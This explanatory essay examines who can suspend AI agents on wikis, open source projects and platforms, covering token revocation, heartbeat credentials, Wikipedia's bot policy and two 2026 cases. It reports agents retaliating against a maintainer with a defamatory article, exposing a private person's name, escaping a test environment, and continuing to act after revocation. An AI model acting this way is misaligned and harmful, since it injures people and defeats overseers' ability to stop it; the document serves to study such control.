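# Who should have the power to suspend an AI agent in volunteer projects, federations and shared platforms

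## What does it mean to suspend an agent, and who is able to do it?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions without a person approving each one. Agents correct encyclopedia articles, propose changes to the source code of shared programs, answer customers' questions and move money. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change or stop its program.

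When an agent does harm, the simplest remedy is for its operator to turn it off. On a shared site this often fails, because the people who see the harm are volunteers or employees of another company, and may not know who the operator is. They can still revoke the permissions or credentials that let the agent act on their site. A suspension is a revocation that they can lift after looking into the case.

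### What an agent needs in order to act

A language model only produces text. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running machines, Perez (2026) gives the example of an email. The model writes a request to send the email, but nothing happens until a separate program with access to an email account carries out the request. That program runs on a host, a server that may belong to the operator or to a cloud company. The model usually runs on separate servers that belong to its provider. The program also needs an account on each outside service, and a credential (a password or digital key) to use that account.

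Turning off one of these leaves the others on, and different parties may control them. If the model stops answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If one tool rejects a request, the program may try again or find another way to do the same thing. Shutting down the host stops the program only until somebody starts it on another machine. Even cutting the electricity, Perez notes, does not reverse messages already sent or payments already made, and it may destroy the logs needed to explain what went wrong.

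The division between the model and the program also makes an agent easier to stop. The program is ordinary software, so closing its account or cancelling its key works whatever the model writes. If the model writes an argument against its own shutdown, that argument is just more text unless the program has the permissions to act on it.

### Who holds a switch

The operator has the widest reach. It can stop the program and cancel every credential at once, though this does not undo what the agent has already done. However, the operator may lack a convenient way to do this. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. They found none for four agents that run autonomously, and on some business platforms a customer could only stop all agents together or withdraw the whole deployment.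 They did not test the products, so undocumented controls may exist. Where an agent works inside a person's own account, that person can also suspend it. Under the scheme in *Delegation Rights* (2026), the user could end the agent's authority and keep the account.

A project maintainer (a volunteer who decides what enters an open source program) or a site administrator can refuse an agent's work and bar its account from the project. The agent keeps running, and its account may still work in other projects on the same platform. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares six open source organisations' rules on AI contributions. It finds the strongest enforcement language at matplotlib, a charting library that bans autonomous agents and reports them to GitHub, which hosts the project. Reporting matters because the ban applies only within the project. After matplotlib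 turned away an agent in February 2026, the agent published an attack on the maintainer.

The hosting platform can close the agent's account across its own service and block the addresses from which the agent connects, but it has no control over the agent's accounts elsewhere. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A host can therefore protect itself without finding the operator if it can recognise the agent's traffic, which is hard with many agents. Only seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined published stable identifiers and network addresses, and six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome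 browser does. A cloud company that rents out the machine the agent runs on can stop the program itself, until the operator moves it elsewhere.

The model provider can stop answering requests from one customer or from everyone. The agent's program keeps running and may be able to call another provider's model; nine of the 30 agents let users choose among providers. Most of the others depend mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a provider that withdraws a model stops many agents that have done nothing wrong. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access returned on July 1.

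A community vote to suspend an agent takes effect only when someone with the necessary access carries it out, or when software does so automatically, as in some blockchain organisations. The suspension covers only what that person or software can control, and the agent keeps working while people vote.

An automatic monitor is a program that watches an agent and revokes its access when a measure crosses a threshold. It can act faster than any person, within the permissions its owner gave it. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they occurred, which suggests that monitors can catch an agent that drifts off its task through small steps that are each sensible on their own. But a monitor won't act on anything its rule doesn't describe. Someone also has to choose the threshold and answer for the mistakes, so giving a monitor the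 power to revoke access amounts to a rule that lets a single decision-maker, in this case software, suspend an agent.

### Being able to stop an agent and being entitled to

The ability to suspend an agent and the recognised right to do so can belong to different people. An engineer at a platform may be able to disable any customer's agent even though no contract allows it. A community may decide to ban an agent but be unable to act because the only person with the password is away. In one case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's, without checking that he had the right to give them.

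Perez tried to measure whether authority or technology is usually missing when an AI system isn't stopped. Two language models coded some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm under his supervision, and he kept 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 632 of the 972, a stop was possible in principle but absent. Of these, 506 lacked an authority to order or carry it out, and 126 lacked the technology. The coding rules raised the authority count by treating most deepfakes and similar content as failures of authority. The pattern was reversed for agentic systems, where 30 of the 35 such cases lacked the technology. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, far too few to settle what is missing when a software agent misbehaves on a shared site.

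*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing an agent's access from ending its authority. Under common law, an operator who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by its dealings with a third party who acts in good faith and has not heard of the revocation. Access can also outlast authority, because a credential can keep working for a time after its owner revokes it.

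For these reasons, designers of agent registries want each change of status recorded. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, lets only an authorised party change a credential's status, and the record gives the old and new status, the reason and the time.

### Suspension, removal and repair

Removal permanently revokes an agent's access, and the technical literature distinguishes it from suspension in several ways. The lifecycle in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that revoking an agent's access does not delete the records an audit would need. *OpenAgenet* treats restoring a suspended credential and issuing a new one as different operations. Lifting a suspension implies that the old permission was sound, whereas issuing a new credential requires a new decision about what the agent may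 do.

Suspension carries a security risk. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised agent may remain a dormant threat after its session ends, because it may keep its registration and trusted relationships. An administrator who suspects a mistake has reason to suspend the agent, but if they suspect that an attacker has taken it over, they have reason to remove its identity altogether.

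Neither measure repairs the damage an agent has already done. Reverting bad edits, refunding payments and correcting records are separate work, and some actions, such as a completed share sale, can't be undone. A suspension may also leave work in progress running. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading how well-managed an agent is, counts an emergency stop only if it halts ongoing work. A suspension that blocks new tasks but lets two hundred queued deletions run would fail that test.

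The scope of a suspension may be one task, one account, one customer's copy of an agent or a whole service. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) sorts emergency powers in blockchain systems by scope, from a single account to an entire network, and separately by who may use them. The two choices are independent, so a project might let any administrator suspend one account but require a vote to shut out all agents. Where a full stop would cause serious loss, Blycha and colleagues propose narrowing what the agent may do instead. For example, an agent that has deleted the wrong files might still be allowed to read files but not delete them.

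### One person or several

Unilateral revocation lets any one authorised person revoke alone, while consensus revocation requires several people or a whole community to agree first. The k-of-n rules fall between these and require at least k of n authorised people to agree. With five administrators, 1-of-5 is unilateral revocation, 3-of-5 requires a majority, and 5-of-5 gives each administrator a veto.

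The number of people who must agree to a suspension, k, affects only the time spent deciding. Stopping time runs from an agent's first harmful act to its last, and it also includes the time taken to notice the harm and for the suspension to take effect. Suppose an agent begins deleting pages from a wiki at 2:00 in the morning. An administrator notices at 2:40, two colleagues have agreed to suspend it by 3:30, and the last deletion happens at 3:35. The stopping time is 95 minutes, and letting the first administrator act alone would have saved at most 50 of them. Lowering k would not shorten the 40 minutes before anyone noticed. Increasing n, the number of people with the power to act, might, since one of them may be awake.

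Published timings seldom follow this division. Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert, so they leave out the time before anyone raised an alarm, and neither of their two intervals separately measures how long people took to reach agreement.

Even when everyone has the power to act alone, people may not use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Any passer-by could have pressed the stop button. According to Perez, riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents prove little about the campaign, but anyone was allowed to press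 the button in both.

### Three settings

In volunteer projects such as Wikipedia and most open source programs, contributors register accounts on servers that belong to a foundation or a company, and volunteers control what those accounts may do within the project. Accountability for harm is weak because project rules assume a person behind each contribution who can vouch for it and respond to questions. In practice, volunteers clean up the harm an agent causes. Manita and Amari quote a member of SymPy, a mathematics library that the agent from the matplotlib case also approached: "In the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing."

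A federation, such as the social network Mastodon, consists of independently run servers or organisations that exchange data under common rules but have no common authority. Each server's administrators control the accounts on that server and answer to its users. They can refuse messages from an agent on another server, but they cannot close its account there. Business agents that work across several companies raise the same problem. In the design of *VERA* (2026), a company can withdraw the permission it passed on, but an agent with another valid authorisation stays active.

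A multi-tenant platform is a company's system that serves many customers, called tenants. The company owns the infrastructure, and each tenant sets up its own agent in an account on it. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither side fully controls or can see what the other contributed. When an agent causes harm, the tenant may have written a bad instruction, or the company may have changed the infrastructure. The person harmed may be the tenant's customer, who has no contract with the company. Contracts can settle in advance who pays, but somebody still has to decide during the incident whether to stop one tenant's agent or all of them.

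### Two ways to go wrong

A wrongful suspension stops an agent that should have kept running. It may be a mistake or an act of bad faith, as when an administrator uses the power to win a quarrel with the operator. It does little harm if the agent fixes spelling, but much more if the agent filters out vandalism or books hospital appointments. An abrupt halt can also do damage by leaving a job half finished. A late suspension stops an agent that people should have stopped sooner. The agent does harm in the meantime, and a fast agent can do a lot in a few minutes.

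Rules that guard against wrongful suspensions tend to make late ones more likely, and vice versa. If one person can suspend an agent alone, a single mistaken or malicious person can do so wrongly, but if everyone must agree, a single absence can delay a suspension that is needed. Washington's transit authority faced a similar choice with the stop buttons on its escalators. For years it did not publicise them because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

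## Does revoking an agent's permission stop it?

Revoking a permission changes a record, and the agent stops only when the programs that carry out its requests act on the change. In the wiki example, the last deletion came five minutes after the administrators agreed. On many systems the delay is much longer.

### Tokens that outlast the decision

An agent usually logs in to a service once and receives an access token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof of permission until a set time. Some services check the token with its issuer at every request and refuse a revoked one immediately. Others check only the issuer's signature and the expiry time, which is faster and works when the issuer is offline, but they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts the lifetime of access tokens at 15 to 60 minutes under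 OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving programs access to accounts.

Suppose an agent is making 20 changes a minute to a site's pages when an administrator revokes its permission. If its token stays valid for another 60 minutes, the agent can make 1,200 more changes, compared with 100 if the token stays valid for 5. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the general rule that the number of actions after a revocation can reach the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. The designers of these systems chose token lifetimes with people in mind, and someone editing by hand might make only 20 changes in an hour.

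Parakhin proposes limiting a credential by the number of actions instead. With a limit of 50, the agent in the example would have to request a new credential every two and a half minutes, and after a revocation it would not get one. A faster agent would use up its 50 actions sooner but could not exceed them. Parakhin simulated an agent that takes 100 actions per time step. After a revocation, it took 6,000 more actions with a token lasting 60 steps, 500 when the issuer sent out a notice that took five steps to arrive, and 50 with the action limit. These totals follow directly from the chosen speeds and delays, so they are not evidence about real systems. In a simulated bank with slower agents, the limit let through about 32 actions, slightly more than the expiring token did. A hijacked agent could use its last 50 actions on the most harmful ones available.

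### Services that have not received the revocation

Each service where an agent has an account keeps its own record of permissions. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) explains that defenders can disable an account or revoke a token and still leave an attacker with working access to another system, which is the problem behind guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in September. Defenders can also overlook a credential, as happened with the root credentials of RubyGems.org, which distributes software written in the Ruby language.

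*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a design for checking each action before an agent takes it. Under this design, a revocation takes effect at a service only when the service observes the revocation. If the authority that issues revocations is offline, nobody can cancel the tokens already in use. A small project that runs this authority on one volunteer's server may be unable to suspend any agent while that server is down.

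An agent may also exchange its token for a second one that works on another service. *ResidualAuth* (2026) points out that the OAuth standard for such exchanges does not require a lasting link between the two, so revoking the first may leave the second valid, depending on the software. Vault, a program that stores and issues credentials, normally revokes a token's descendants along with it, but it also allows "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and so are not revoked this way.

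### Sub-agents, copies and queued work

Many agents split a job among sub-agents, which they start and give credentials. Deochake describes a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a program and then begins producing faulty repairs. The operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents hold tokens valid for an hour and keep publishing bad code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a stop signal pass from an agent to everything it started.

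Commercial products so far provide only part of what is needed to stop an agent. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch" that controls access to the model at launch, with wider containment of agents planned for later. Khan found in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) that stop commands in widely used agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, do not always halt work in progress.

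An agent that can change its own code may produce new versions of itself and run several at once. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent with permission to spend 100 units. It makes two copies, and each passes a check against the original's limit, so together they can spend 200. If the operator then revokes the original's permission, a copy that was offline at the time may return and use a stored permission. Restoring an old version from a backup may also revive permissions that the operator revoked long ago.

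Zhu and Wang's design checks every action against an up-to-date record of which versions the agent came from. Revoking one version also disables every version derived from it, unless someone authorises those again. A restored version counts as new and does not get its old permissions back. Their software was correct in all 32 test decisions. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the checking program, so an agent that reached the same service another way would not be stopped.

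Revoking an agent's token may not stop work the agent has already queued, such as a payment in another company's queue or a job scheduled for midnight. The receiving service checked the token when it accepted the instruction and may not check again. The payment can still go out after an administrator has revoked the token and confirmed that the agent's program has closed.

### When a revocation counts as complete

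Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what must happen before a revocation counts as complete. The issuer must stop granting or extending permissions under the old authorisation. Each service that can carry out the agent's actions must then install a barrier that rejects any further action under that authorisation, including those already waiting. Someone must also account for every instruction in transit by matching it to a record that the receiving service accepted it, rejected it or let it expire. Without this check, two services could each correctly report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them.

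Work that another organisation has also authorised can continue only after it is explicitly switched to that organisation's authorisation. The procedure ends in one of three verdicts: complete, not complete or indeterminate. If a service cannot report what work it has left, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the administrator waits.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on their own software, using a separate worker process and harmless records in place of real actions. In five of them, the worker had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop it. In two of these, the controller only sent a cancellation request, and the action went through even though the worker acknowledged the request. In another, the controller withdrew the authorisation without installing a barrier at the service, and the action still went through. In the remaining two, it did both, and the barrier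 blocked the action. All 17 cases came out as predicted. The results support the logic of the design, but they don't show whether outside companies would supply the evidence the procedure needs.

Large systems often place gateways between agents and their tools. A gateway is a program that checks an agent's permission before it passes on a request, and it may keep a local copy of that permission. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation in such a system into six stages:

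1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a notice for sending.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving server stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent and confirms that it has done so.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period of observation.

The researchers count the revocation as complete only at the end of the observation period. To test whether the earlier stages could mislead an administrator, they set up eight gateways on a network of 16 cloud machines, with two receiving servers that each passed notices to four gateways. They then cut the link between one receiving server and its gateways. That server acknowledged and stored the revocation as usual, but its four gateways never received it. Of 225 calls sent after the revocation, 112 took effect, all the calls assigned to those gateways. The result was the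 same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. After the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every call. The proportion of calls that took effect depends on how the researchers divided them among the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own actions, running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older OpenAI model. They revoked its permission after its first call to a tool. When the revocation reached the gateways, all 31 of the agent's further calls failed. When it reached only the receiving server, the agent made 344 further calls, which altered files or databases 145 times. The test shows that a live agent can keep making changes after a revocation. But the agent completed very few of its assigned tasks, so the test doesn't show how much harm a more capable one would do.

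A "revoked" message on an administrator's screen may therefore mean only that the issuer has recorded the change. Whoever suspends an agent should also watch the site's own log for further activity.

### Credentials that lapse unless someone renews them

Deochake's remedy is a heartbeat credential, which stops working unless the program in charge of the agent, called its parent, keeps renewing it. The parent issues a short signed message, or heartbeat, every 10 seconds, and each of its sub-agents attaches the latest one to its requests. The service checks the signature with a key it already holds and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old.

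The operator stops the sub-agents by stopping the parent. Services don't need to receive a notice, because each one uses its own clock to detect that the heartbeats have stopped. The sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds (the 30-second age limit plus the 10-second interval), plus or minus any error in the service's clock. An agent making 20 changes a minute could make about 13 in that time.

Deochake tested this with five sub-agents running on a language model. With ordinary tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 45 seconds after their parent shut down, and the tokens would have stayed valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats signed by the parent, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In a separate test, a sub-agent was told to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It tried ten times and failed each time. Heartbeats do not help if an attacker steals the parent's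 signing key, because the attacker can then issue valid ones. In that case, someone must tell every service to reject the key.

The scheme also stops a well-behaved agent if a renewal fails. If heartbeats fail to arrive for 40 seconds, every sub-agent that depends on them freezes, and the service cannot distinguish this from a deliberate revocation. In Deochake's simulation, losing one heartbeat in ten led services to refuse only 0.15% of legitimate requests. But each loss in the simulation was independent of the others, whereas a crashed server loses all its heartbeats at once. A longer grace period would reduce these wrongful suspensions, but it would give a harmful agent the same extra time. If an agent filters vandalism out of an encyclopedia, a brief server failure could let vandalism through even though nobody had decided to suspend the agent.

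If nobody does anything, an agent with an ordinary token continues, while one with a heartbeat credential stops. A project that uses heartbeat credentials therefore has to decide who must keep authorising the agent, as well as who may stop it. In Deochake's scheme, a program sends the heartbeats, so an agent that begins deleting pages at 2 a.m. keeps its access until a person or a monitor stops that program.

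A project could also require people to approve a renewal at longer intervals, such as once a day. If all five administrators had to approve it, any one of them could stop the agent by refusing, though only when the next renewal fell due. The agent could also stop because one administrator was on holiday. If any one administrator could renew it alone, all five would have to refuse to stop it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that frequent approvals tire people and lead them to grant broad permissions that remove the need to ask again.

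### What slow revocation means for who should decide

Deciding quickly to revoke an agent's permission helps little if the decision takes effect slowly. Suppose one administrator can revoke permission alone and does so at once, but the agent's token keeps working for another hour. At 20 changes a minute, the agent can make 1,200 more changes. On a second site, three administrators must agree, which takes ten minutes, and tokens last five minutes. The agent can make 200 changes while they confer and 100 afterwards, for a total of 300, a quarter as many as on the first site.

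If a site checks its own list of blocked accounts before it accepts each change, a block takes effect almost immediately, and the ten-minute wait for agreement accounts for all 200 extra changes. The number of people who must agree therefore matters most where revocation works quickly. Where tokens last for an hour, shortening them will often prevent more changes than letting one person act alone.

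The delay also affects who should hold the power to suspend an agent. An operator may be able to reach every copy and sub-agent, but if revocation depends on tokens expiring, it may take an hour to take effect on a given site. An administrator who can block the account on that site can prevent the next change. This favours letting the administrator act first, while the operator finds the sub-agents and clears the queues.

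## How have volunteer projects stopped agents?

On Wikipedia, one administrator can stop an agent's edits immediately, because the site's software rejects changes from a blocked account. The maintainers of an open source program usually have less control, because GitHub or another host controls the agent's account. In early 2026, Wikipedia volunteers and open source maintainers each had to deal with an agent whose operator had not asked permission. In each case, one person acted without waiting for a vote, and the outcome depended on how much that person controlled.

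### Group approval and one-person blocks

The English-language Wikipedia had rules for automated accounts, or bots, years before language models could write an article. Its bot policy, as of May 2024, describes bots as programs that generally need no further human decisions once someone has launched them, which is also true of most agents. An operator who wants to run a bot files a public request stating exactly what it will do, and other editors can comment and ask questions. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with programming experience whose membership the community approves, then decides. A member usually allows a short trial first, during which the operator must check the bot's edits and repair its mistakes. If the bot works and the discussion shows that editors want the task done, the group approves it. The approval covers only that task, so a bot approved to remove deleted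 categories from articles needs a new approval before it can remove deleted files.

Stopping a bot is much quicker. Any administrator may block an account that performs automated tasks without approval, or an approved bot that does something outside its approval. As of April 2024, Wikipedia's blocking policy lets administrators block unapproved or malfunctioning bots without warning, usually with no end date. For suspected bots on ordinary user accounts, the bot policy recommends a "soft" block, which stops the account from editing but lets the person behind it edit under another.

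A bot needs a group's approval to start, but one person can stop it. This difference makes sense when a mistaken block does less harm than a mistaken approval. A mistaken block usually just delays a task until somebody lifts the block, whereas a mistaken approval may leave volunteers to find and undo thousands of bad edits, since bots work faster than people and each of their edits gets less scrutiny. The argument is weaker for a bot that removes vandalism, because vandalism stays on the page while the bot is blocked.

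The bot policy also offers milder measures than a block. When an approved bot goes wrong, editors should first try its stop button, if it has one, which is a control on the bot's user page that its program checks as it runs. Editors other than the operator can use it, even if they are not administrators, and it can halt one task while the others continue. However, the policy only encourages operators to provide a stop button, and unlike a block, it works only if the bot's program reads the page and stops. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, editors ask for a block on the administrators' noticeboard and must tell the operator. An administrator can also limit a block to as many as ten pages, which would suit a bot that is damaging one article but working properly elsewhere.

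The policy's speed limit restricts the harm a bot can do before anyone notices. An administrator's power to block the bot gives no protection until then. Bots should not exceed twenty edits a minute without explicit approval, and those on trial should run slowly enough for people to review their work.

Wikipedia administrators must give a clear reason for each block and be able to defend it. They may not block someone they are in a dispute with over an article's content, and they should consult colleagues when in doubt. A blocked user can ask for another administrator to review the case. Wikipedia also forbids what its editors call wheel warring. If a second administrator reverses a block, the first may not simply impose it again, and the two must seek agreement from others.

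Whether a bot keeps its approval is a separate decision from whether its block is lifted. The community makes that decision through a discussion on the bots' noticeboard, and can revoke the approval or attach new conditions. The Bot Approvals Group has no authority over the operator's conduct, which editors handle through their ordinary dispute procedures. A bot also loses its permission, after a week's notice, if neither it nor its operator has been active for two years.

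The rules are stricter for bots with administrators' powers, such as deleting pages. The operator must already be an administrator, and the community must agree to the task before the Bot Approvals Group assesses the software. The operator should shut the bot down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. An operator who loses administrator status normally loses it for the bot as well.

### Why a community ban can afford to be slow

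On Wikipedia, a block is a technical restriction on an account, whereas a ban is a formal decision that a person may not edit all or part of the site. The April 2024 version of Wikipedia's banning policy generally leaves bans to the community or the Arbitration Committee, a panel that rules on serious disputes. Administrators can impose bans alone only in topic areas where one of these groups has authorised it.

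Community discussions of sanctions must stay open for at least 24 hours. The minimum is 72 hours for a ban from the whole site, unless there is little opposition and the outcome is obvious after 24. Only the views of editors outside the underlying dispute count. An uninvolved administrator then judges the strength of the arguments, announces the decision and carries out any block it requires.

In an urgent case, an administrator can block a bot's account first, and the community can then take three days to discuss the case while the account makes no edits. If nobody could act until the discussion closed, a bot making twenty edits a minute could make 28,800 edits in 24 hours and 86,400 in 72.

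A ban works better against agents whose operators are known. Wikipedia counts a bot account as an alternative account of its operator, so a ban on a known operator covers every bot that person runs. It also covers good edits, so a banned person cannot use helpful corrections as a way back in. When the operator is unknown, editors have to recognise the same person's next account by its behaviour. Wikipedia's policy allows them to apply the same sanction to a new account if it behaves like a banned editor in the same context and seems to exist only for that purpose. This test may produce more mistakes with agents, because strangers who use the same model and software can produce very similar edits.

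### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and it also created several articles. According to *TomWikiAssist*, a report by The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, one of the new articles was good enough to pass a casual review. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as machine-made and flagged it on March 6. In reply, the account disclosed that it was an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and run with OpenClaw, which GitHub (2026) describes as a personal AI assistant that runs on users' own devices.

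One editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. An administrator blocked the account. The operator had never applied for approval, so the bot policy allowed the block without discussion.

The blocked agent could still edit its own talk page, where other editors leave messages for an account. Blocked users normally keep this access so they can explain themselves and appeal. Less than a week later, the administrator who had imposed the block used the page to ask what the agent was for. The agent replied at length the next day and named its supposed operator. It was also asked whether the operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. In *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on TomWikiAssist's own blog, the agent answers that the operator had set a general direction, while the agent chose the articles and nobody reviewed the edits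 before they appeared.

An editor posted the stop string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent wrote a formal complaint on its talk page accusing the editor of incivility and harassment. Because the block kept it off the noticeboard for such complaints, it asked an uninvolved editor to file one there for it. An administrator then removed its talk page access too. The agent continued to post elsewhere, in the blog post of March 12 and in messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

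The block was well founded, and even the agent called it fair in its post. Closing the talk page is harder to judge, since it removed the easiest way to appeal. But the operator could still have appealed through a separate request system, which is open to users who have lost that page. The agent had also named a private person. Under the blocking policy, disclosing someone's personal information is grounds for a protective block, whether or not the information is accurate. Under the bot policy, the agent should not have been answering at all. Operators must make sure a person deals with messages about a bot, and they should not reply from the bot's account.

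Leaving the page open let the administrator ask whether the operator had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, which bears on who is responsible for the edits. The agent answered, but nobody could readily verify what it said. The conversation also took up volunteers' time. The Wikipedian concluded that the agent caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia.

### A stop signal that anyone could post

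Any editor could halt the agent by writing the stop string on a page that the agent read, without an administrator's powers or a colleague's agreement. The stop string lacked the safeguards of a block, such as the duty to give a reason or a procedure for having the block lifted.

The string proved unreliable. According to The Wikipedian, the editor whom the agent had accused looked through the operator's public code and found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. That would explain the second failure, though the agent claimed in its post only that the string doesn't affect its responses. The string seemed to work only once, and the agent may have gone quiet for another reason. An operator can also have the program delete the string before the model sees it, or switch to a model that doesn't react to it. The block on the account held throughout because Wikipedia enforced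 it on its own servers.

A string on a public page can also stop programs that nobody meant to stop. During the matplotlib case a month earlier, people had posted the same kind of string around the agent's pages on GitHub. When the maintainer whom the agent had attacked asked several chatbots to research the incident, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two commenters on his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* blamed the strings for Claude's refusals. If they were right, an attempt to suspend the agent had interfered with its victim's research.

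### What Wikipedia's editors disagreed about

Editors had been arguing about agents since mid-February, in a discussion that drew more than 140 comments from over 36 people. Some thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" was enough. Under that rule, fast or large-scale edits that cause errors or go against consensus have to stop, whether a program or a person makes them, and an administrator may block the account if they continue. Others replied that an agent can work at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did, and so never attract the attention a fast bot would.

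The two sides were largely discussing different parts of the time it takes to stop an agent. Administrators already have the authority to block an unapproved agent once somebody identifies it, so a new rule would save little time at that stage. The objection concerns how long it takes to notice the agent in the first place. TomWikiAssist was easy to identify because its prose looked machine-written and it admitted to being an AI agent. An agent that wrote better and disclosed nothing could keep editing for much longer, no matter how few people had to agree to a block.

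Some editors suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke. One editor replied that this made no difference to how they should proceed. That is true for a block, which applies to the account no matter who is typing. Whether the account is run by a person or an agent matters more for a ban, or for deciding who should repair the damage. The agent also disclosed a name. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, but editors could not tell whether a human was responsible for the disclosure or whether the name was correct.

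On March 19, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, an account called HermeneuticMind. It had made machine-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and used residential proxies, which route traffic through the internet connections of ordinary households. The account went quiet, and an administrator blocked it. Administrators can block each account quickly, but an operator like this can register another and connect from a different address. Blocking whole ranges of addresses might shut out innocent people, so the blocking policy tells administrators to check first who else is using them.

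The community tightened its rules on AI writing the same month. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the new guideline bars text generated by language models from both new and existing articles, whereas the previous one covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing. Beutler Ink reports in *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* that the vote was 40 to 2, that TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the change, and that some observers doubted whether anyone could enforce it. The guideline gives administrators grounds to act against a slow, careful agent as well as a fast one, but somebody still has to recognise the text as AI-generated.

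### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun, also running on OpenClaw, used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to propose a small change to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected the proposal on February 10. The project required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code. The maintainers had also set this task aside to help new programmers learn, and they later decided that the improvement was not worth making.

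The next day, the agent published an article of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh writes in the first post of the series that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him, and that it accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the article from the discussion of its rejected code. It later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects.

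Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's actions from public records of the account's activity. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in and kept working for the remaining 51. The account was still proposing code the following week. In the Wikipedia case, by contrast, the block stopped the agent from editing any article.

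Matplotlib's maintainers could keep the agent's code out of the project, and one of them did so alone. They could also have barred its account from the project. Neither step would have stopped the agent from publishing its article attacking a maintainer elsewhere or from sending proposals to other projects. Involving a second maintainer in the decision would not have prevented the attack either, though it might have changed whom the article named.

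**GitHub** had much more control. Shambaugh notes in his fourth post that the agent made its proposals, comments and blog posts through GitHub's command-line tool. GitHub also hosted the blog, as shown by the web address of the attack, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *12th February 2026*. Suspending one account could therefore have stopped the agent's proposals to every project on GitHub and its posts on that blog. Shambaugh's posts record no suspension while the agent was running. He asked GitHub's staff not to delete the account, to preserve a public record of the incident. GitHub could have met that request by suspending the account and leaving its old pages visible, but the attack would then have stayed online unless GitHub hid it separately.

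The operator said that they had switched among models from several companies, so that no one **model provider** could see everything the agent was doing. If one company had cut the operator off, the agent could have continued with another's model. Shambaugh points out that OpenClaw agents can also run on openly available models, which no provider can withdraw once people have downloaded them. The developers of OpenClaw could not withdraw their program either, because copies were already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

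**The operator** could have stopped the agent, but nobody else knew who that was. Shambaugh published a request for the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. They came forward about six days after the attack but didn't explain why they had left the agent running until then. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. The agent's last known post was titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which suggests that the operator planned the shutdown, though Shambaugh doesn't say who ended it.

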